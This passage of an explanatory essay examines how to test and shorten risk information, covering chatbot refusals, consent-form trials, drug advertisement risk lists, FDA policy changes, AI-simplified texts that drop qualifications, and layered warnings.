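Separate results for stronger and weaker readers matter because the average can hide a failure in one group. Suppose 97 of 100 stronger readers and 79 of 100 weaker readers say they would wait before taking the ibuprofen. The combined result is 88%, with an interval from about 83% to 92%, which looks like a comfortable pass even though 21 of the weaker readers might take a tablet that could harm them.

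Each participant should also see a correct answer to an easy question, such as whether to take ibuprofen with food, and say whether they would follow it. A second group would see that answer without reading the refusal. If the first group is much less willing to follow it, the refusal has made people suspicious of the chatbot in general, and that suspicion may partly explain the good scores on the third question.

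A medicine leaflet stays the same until its manufacturer changes it, but a chatbot may word a refusal differently every time. The chatbot company could collect 200 refusals, prompted by different ways of asking about the two medicines, and show each participant a different one. The score would then reflect differences in the chatbot's wording as well as differences among readers. A single approved text would be easier to test, and the software could insert it whenever this question comes up, but it would fit some users' questions badly.

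A new version of the model can change the wording of its refusals. The EU requires another consultation with readers when a company makes significant changes to a leaflet, but lets the company rely on an earlier test of a sufficiently similar one, which regulators call bridging. An AI company could do something similar after each update by collecting a new set of refusals and checking whether they still state what remains unanswered, why, and what to do next. If they do, the earlier test result could stand. If one refusal in ten, say, no longer gives the reason, the company would test on readers again.

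The company should compare each new set with the wording that readers last tested, not with the wording from the previous version of the model. Otherwise, ten updates could each make a change too small to trigger a test, and together leave users with a message that no reader had tested.

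## Shorter consent forms and drug advertisements: completeness against comprehension

When Knapp and colleagues revised the information sheet for a leukemia trial, they removed only repetition, and readers found more of the answers in much less time. Once the repetition is gone, shortening a text further usually means leaving out facts, which lowers its completeness, the share of the relevant facts it contains. This may be worthwhile if readers understand the remaining facts better, or equally well in less time.

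### Two trials of shorter consent forms

The largest test of a shorter consent form was part of START, a trial of when people with HIV should begin drug treatment. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 154 research sites in 21 countries to use either a concise or a standard form, and 4,229 people answered questions after signing. The concise form had simpler sentences and less repetition, and used tables and lists. Both forms contained everything the regulations required.

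Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, asked 334 American adults to imagine they were patients considering a stroke prevention trial. Each person read one of three forms. The long one came from a real drug company trial. The researchers made the medium one by removing repetition, simplifying the language, putting the risks in tables and adding timelines of clinic visits. The short one followed a template for summaries drafted by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). People could not look back at the form while answering 14 questions.

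| Form | Words | Reading grade | Understood randomization | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START, standard | 5,927 | 10.3 | 82.0% | 13 of 16 (median) |
| START, concise | 1,821 | 9.2 | 80.2% | 13 of 16 (median) |
| Stroke trial, long | 7,080 | 10.7 | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| Stroke trial, medium | 3,941 | 6.0 | 73.8% | 79.3% |
| Stroke trial, short | 1,376 | 5.3 | 71.0% | 69.3% |

In START, the concise form only matched the standard one. Grady and colleagues had designed the comparison to show that the concise form did not lower understanding of randomization by more than 7.5 points. It passed easily, with a 95% confidence interval, adjusted for differences between sites, that ran from about four points worse to five points better.

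The short form in the stroke study also only matched the long one overall, while the medium form did significantly better than both. The medium form differed from the long one in both length and writing, so the trial can't show how much of the 13.6-point gain came from having less to read. The medium and short forms had similar reading levels, and both used tables and timelines, so the ten-point gap between them is more likely due to what the short form left out.

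The answers to individual questions support this. Short-form readers did nearly as well as medium-form readers on randomization. They were also not significantly worse at naming the drug's most common risk: 57.3% named it, compared with 68.2% of medium-form readers and 31.1% of long-form readers. About nine tenths of the medium form's lead over the short form came from the other 12 questions. The short form seems to have conveyed the main points but not the details. Among its readers, 14.5% wanted more information about the study's procedures, compared with 2.9% of long-form readers.

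A shorter form that leaves people as well informed as a longer one is still better because it takes less time to read, provided that the facts it omits don't matter. At an average reading speed, the short form takes about six minutes and the long one 31. In START, 10.7% of people thought the concise form was too long, compared with 19.2% for the standard form.

Neither trial shows that shorter forms help the people who struggle most. In START, 73% of participants who had not finished high school understood randomization, compared with 93% of those with postgraduate education, and the concise form did not significantly change the effect of education. Emanuel and colleagues report that the medium form neither raised nor lowered comprehension among less educated and minority participants. Only 36 people with a high school education or less read that form, so the trial could easily have missed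 a benefit.

START participants had also talked to research staff before they signed, and the staff may have filled the gaps left by either form, which could explain why the forms made so little difference. The concise form was also only about one grade easier to read, because sponsors and ethics committees had resisted simplification. People in the stroke study had only the text, so it is a better test of the writing, though it is less useful for predicting what happens in a clinic.

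A test score can also fail to show what a shorter form leaves out. In sample passages that Grady and colleagues reproduce, the section on risks shrank from 616 words to 211. The shorter version omitted a warning that somebody at home or at work might notice the HIV medicines and discover the infection. That could be the most important risk in the form for a woman whose husband doesn't know she has HIV, but omitting it would not lower anyone's score unless the test included a question about it.

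### Three warnings or twelve

The decision to leave out a warning depends on how much harm the warning could prevent as well as on how many people would understand it. In an invented example, a medicine has 12 possible warnings, and 80% of readers understand each warning when a notice lists only three, compared with 35% when it lists all 12.

A notice reaches a harm when a reader understands its warning about that harm. The share of preventable harm a notice reaches is the share it covers multiplied by the share of readers who understand its warnings.

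| How the harm is distributed | Harm reached by three warnings | Harm reached by 12 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| The first three warnings cover 90% of it | 90% × 80% = 72% | 35% |
| All 12 warnings cover equal shares | 25% × 80% = 20% | 35% |

The short notice is better if its three warnings cover more than about 44% of the preventable harm (35 divided by 80). To choose between the notices, a company therefore needs to know which risks do the most damage, as well as how well people understand each notice. A drug company can estimate the damage from trials and reports of side effects. A chatbot's maker would have to find out which kinds of wrong answer people act on, and what happens as a result.

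The total also doesn't show who goes unwarned. Suppose the three warnings cover 90% of the harm, and the other 10% falls entirely on people with kidney disease. The short notice then reaches twice as much harm as the long one, but it doesn't warn those people about their own risk. A company might reasonably keep a fourth warning for them even if it slightly lowered everyone else's understanding.

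### Television advertisements with fewer risks

American television advertisements for prescription drugs must state the drug's major risks, and the list can be long. Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018) tested a shorter list in *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure*. They studied three groups of 500 adults who said they had depression, insomnia or high cholesterol. Each person saw an advertisement for a drug for their own condition, with either the original list or only the serious risks that a patient could do something about. Some versions also disclosed that the list left out other risks.

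*FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info* (Mezher, 2017) gives the number of risks in each version. The results come from a table that Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes television drug advertising, reprinted in its *Comments on Knowledge Ecology International’s August 3, 2020, Citizen Petition* (2020). The key risks are the serious and actionable ones, which appeared in both versions.

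| Drug | Risks named, original and limited | Key risks recalled | Key risks recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilify (depression) | 17 and 8 | 12% and 16% | 68% and 73% |
| Lunesta (insomnia) | 11 and 6 | 20% and 24% | 70% and 75% |
| Crestor (high cholesterol) | 6 and 4 | 28% and 33% | 72% and 73% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the last. People who saw the limited lists were also better at recognizing the benefits of the depression and insomnia drugs. But the gains in recall are small. Of the risks kept in the limited versions (eight, six and four), viewers recalled an average of 1.0 to 1.2 from the original lists and 1.3 to 1.4 from the limited ones.

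The opening wording may explain part of the gain. The limited versions began by warning of "serious reactions," or life-threatening ones for Abilify, while the originals began with milder statements such as "Crestor is not right for everyone." Public Citizen points out that the stronger opening could have made people listen more closely. A fair comparison would have used the same opening for both lists.

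Suppose the shorter lists caused the whole gain, people who saw the full lists recalled the minor risks as often as the key ones, and recalling a risk is enough to count it as reached. Then the limited list for Abilify would do better than the full list only if its eight risks covered more than 75% of the preventable harm (12 divided by 16). The figures for Lunesta and Crestor would be 83% and 85%. Serious risks may well account for that much harm, but the experiment didn't measure it. These thresholds are much higher than the 44% in the invented example because real viewers gained much less from the shorter lists.

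Recall is also an incomplete measure of what a drug advertisement should achieve. A viewer can't buy the drug without seeing a doctor, so she may only need to recognize the risk that applies to her and mention it at the appointment.

A company can sometimes make warnings clearer without cutting any. In an earlier FDA study, which Public Citizen quotes, people understood the risks better when they appeared as on-screen text while a voice read them aloud, and this did not reduce people's understanding of the benefits. Betts and colleagues presented the risks only in audio in their experiment.

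### American regulators change direction

In 2017 the FDA considered letting companies use shorter lists of risks in drug advertisements (Brennan, 2017, *Stakeholders Weigh FDA Proposal to Limit Risk Info in DTC Advertisements*). Advertisements would have named risks that were severe, serious or actionable, and added a disclosure such as "This is not a full list of risks and side effects."

PhRMA, the drug industry's lobbying group, supported a shorter list but wanted it to contain only risks that were both serious and actionable, rather than either one. If a drug occasionally caused liver failure that nobody could predict or prevent, PhRMA's rule could leave that risk out, because a patient taking the drug could do nothing about it. But she could decide not to take the drug, and the risk would be a strong reason to consider that.

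The FDA has since moved toward fuller disclosure. Under guidance from 1997, advertisers can state the major risks on air and send viewers to a website, phone number, print advertisement or doctor for the rest. In September 2025 the FDA called this option a loophole that companies had used to "conceal critical safety risks," and said it would write a rule to close it. The agency expected to publish its proposal in December 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' law firm note *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026). The rule would require advertisements to summarize all the side effects, the reasons not to take the drug, and its effectiveness. On November 11, 2026, it was still at an early stage, according to Zywicki's *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (2026).

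For many drugs, the summary fills several pages. An announcer speaking 150 words a minute would need ten minutes to read a 1,500-word summary. The law firm therefore thinks the rule could end most television advertising of prescription drugs. Zywicki, who opposes the rule, quotes the agency's expectation of "a decrease or cessation of product advertising." The administration denies that the change amounts to a ban, according to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026). It argues that complete safety information would help people make informed decisions.

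The experiment on shorter lists gives little support to that argument. People remembered slightly fewer of the key risks when an advertisement named 17 instead of eight, and they would probably remember even fewer from a list several times as long. Adding minor risks could even make a drug seem safer. RAPS's *FDA to study drug risk information* mentions research in which people perceived more risk when an advertisement gave limited information.

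The rule is easier to defend if television drug advertisements do more harm than good. Public Citizen believes that they lead patients to press doctors for drugs that may not be the best choice. A rule that drove the advertisements off the air would prevent this, even if nobody understood a longer list of risks. It would also stop advertisements that prompt people to see a doctor about an illness they had ignored. Studies of comprehension can't settle whether advertising drugs to the public is good for them.

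### When an AI system does the shortening

AI models can now simplify a document in seconds, so readers no longer depend on its author to do it. In a 2025 randomized study by Google researchers, people who read AI-simplified texts scored about four percentage points higher on comprehension questions than people who read the originals. The gain was larger for biomedical articles.

An easier text can also be less accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee found in 2025 that AI summaries of scientific papers often dropped qualifications and made the results sound more general than they were. Suppose a paper reports that a drug reduced migraines in adults under 65 over 12 weeks, and a summary states that the drug reduces migraines. A woman of 80 could understand the summary and still wrongly conclude that researchers had tested the drug on people her age.

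Replacing a hard word with a simpler one is different from removing a condition. One edit to the medium consent form in the stroke study replaced "reimbursed" with "getting paid back," which loses no information. But consider the rule that a saver can pay a total of £20,000 a year into all her Isas. If a chatbot shortens this to "You can put £20,000 in an Isa this year," the sentence is clearer but will mislead someone who has already put £5,000 into another Isa.

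Before simplifying a text, a company could list the conditions that limit each claim, such as whom it applies to, for how long and with what exceptions. It could then check which conditions remain in the simplified version and ask test readers about each one. It might ask the saver, for example, how much more she can pay in if she put £5,000 into another Isa in April.

### Who uses the full version

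Many people who need complete information rely on others to read it for them. A pharmacist may look up a rare interaction that no patient would think to check. A journalist or consumer group can compare a company's claims with its documents and warn the public. If an injured customer sues, a court can see what the company knew and disclosed.

These readers can be valuable. For example, Anthropic agreed to make a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 visible after researchers read about it in the long system card. The launch announcement left the safeguard out, so if the company had published only that, users would have had no way to learn about it, however clear the announcement was.

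Consent forms have expert readers too. Emanuel and colleagues point out that an ethics committee can review the form but not the conversations between staff and participants, so it can't check how staff will explain a risk that the form omits. Grady and colleagues note that participants can also keep the form and show it to someone they trust. A patient who didn't understand a paragraph about drug interactions may still want her own doctor to read it.

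Readers with unusual risks, such as the woman hiding her HIV medicines, have the strongest claim to complete information, because details that seem like clutter to almost everyone else may be vital to them. There is also a moral objection to letting a company decide what these readers need to know. Millum and Bromwich hold that hiding a relevant risk can make consent invalid.

These are good reasons to publish the full version and make it easy to find, but not to show all of it to every reader at once. The pharmacist and the court can use a separate document. So can a person with an unusual risk, but only if she knows she should.

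### Putting information in a second layer

The usual compromise is to give people a short notice and refer them to a longer document. Smith, Wolf and colleagues (2013), in *The development and testing of a brief (‘gist-based’) supplementary colorectal cancer screening*, designed a four-page leaflet to go with England's 15-page booklet about bowel cancer screening. The leaflet began with what experts considered essential and told readers where to find more. The researchers tested it on 28 people in three rounds and revised it until at least 80% of readers correctly judged each of eight statements true or false. It took two revisions before enough readers recognised that an abnormal result does not always mean cancer.

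Some of the researchers' cuts are questionable. They kept the text about follow-up tests to a minimum because people reading the old booklet had found it very upsetting and stopped engaging. This may have kept some readers from giving up, but a person who would refuse the follow-up test has a good reason to think about it before she takes the first one. The researchers also tested only the leaflet, so the results don't show how many readers would go on to the booklet.

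Other evidence suggests that few would. Emanuel and colleagues cite research showing that people who receive a summary along with a standard consent form routinely ignore the full form. In the television experiment, a bias-corrected measure of how many viewers recognized the disclosure that other risks existed ranged from 63% to 70%. Recognizing the disclosure is much easier than acting on it. FDA's *Utilization of Adequate Provision Among Low to Non-Internet Users* (2018) describes the agency's plan to study the people least likely to look up the full risks on a website.

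The invented medicine shows when this neglect matters. Suppose a notice gives the first three warnings and a link leads to the other nine. Let *s* be the share of preventable harm that the first three cover, *o* the share of readers who open the link, and *v* the share of those who understand each warning there. The share of harm that the two layers reach is:

0.8*s* + (1 − *s*)*ov*

If the first three warnings cover 90% of the harm, the first layer alone reaches 72% of it, and the second can add at most ten points. If the harm is evenly spread, the first layer reaches only 20%. To match the 35% that a single long notice would reach, at least 20% of readers then have to both open the second layer and understand it (*ov*). If 80% of those who open it understand it, a quarter of all readers have to open it. If only 35% understand it, 57% have to. Layers therefore work best when the second layer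 contains little that most readers need. If it contains a lot, a company should find out how many people open it before relying on it.

Ordering the warnings by severity keeps them all on the page, so no link is needed. Markell, Odouard and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Perceptions of Safety Information in Direct-to-Consumer Print Advertisements for Alzheimer Drugs*, showed 1,007 American adults advertisements for a fictional drug whose risks were based on those of a real drug that can cause severe brain swelling and bleeding. Print advertisements must summarize all the risks but don't have to make the severe ones prominent. When the advertisement described benefits and common side effects in words, adding the severe ones raised the drug's perceived risk from 2.90 to 3.38 on a five-point scale and lowered people's willingness to use or recommend it from 2.93 to 2.49. When it gave numbers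 instead, adding the severe side effects made no significant difference.

Markell and colleagues measured impressions, so their results don't show whether people understood the risks. They do suggest that a severe risk buried in small print can give readers a much better opinion of a drug than they would otherwise have. A form or advertisement can put the worst risks first without leaving any out. But every reader gets the same order, and a risk that is minor for most readers may be the worst one for somebody who is pregnant.

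Changing when people receive information can give them more time to read it, or less to read at once. At START sites that always mailed the consent form before the visit, 86.0% of participants understood randomization, compared with 77.9% at other sites. Adjusting for other differences reduced the gap to 5.8 percentage points, still larger than any effect of shortening the form. The researchers didn't assign sites to mail forms, so the sites that did may simply have been better run. Mailing forms early costs little and would be easy to test in a randomized trial.

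A company can also spread warnings over time. A patient could learn about a drug's serious risks before she chooses it, and get storage instructions when she collects it. Any risk that might change her choice has to come first, because a warning after she has started treatment may be too late. She may also leave later messages unread, especially if the early ones seemed irrelevant.

A chatbot could tailor the warnings to each user. If a user has told it that she has kidney disease, it can put the kidney warning first. In the invented example, three warnings would be better than all 12 if they covered more than 44% of her own preventable harm, whatever the pattern among other people. But the chatbot may lack the information to choose well. Participants in the British study of medical chatbots often left out symptoms, and users may also forget to mention an illness or prefer not to. A user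 also can't see which warnings the chatbot has left out, so she can't tell whether it chose badly.

Giving further details on request lets users choose what they learn, and chatbots are well suited to it. A user can ask whether a drug is safe with alcohol and get a one-sentence answer instead of searching a booklet. But someone who has never heard that grapefruit can interact with some medicines won't ask about it. This is the same problem as the unopened link, and it may be worse, because a link at least shows that there is more to read.

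The first layer could reduce this problem by naming the people who most need the second. "There are nine more warnings. Read them before you take this if you are pregnant, have kidney disease or take another medicine" gives those readers a stronger reason to look further than a general notice like "This is not a full list", and lets the others stop. A tester could include people from each of those groups and record how many open the link and how many then find the warning that applies to them.
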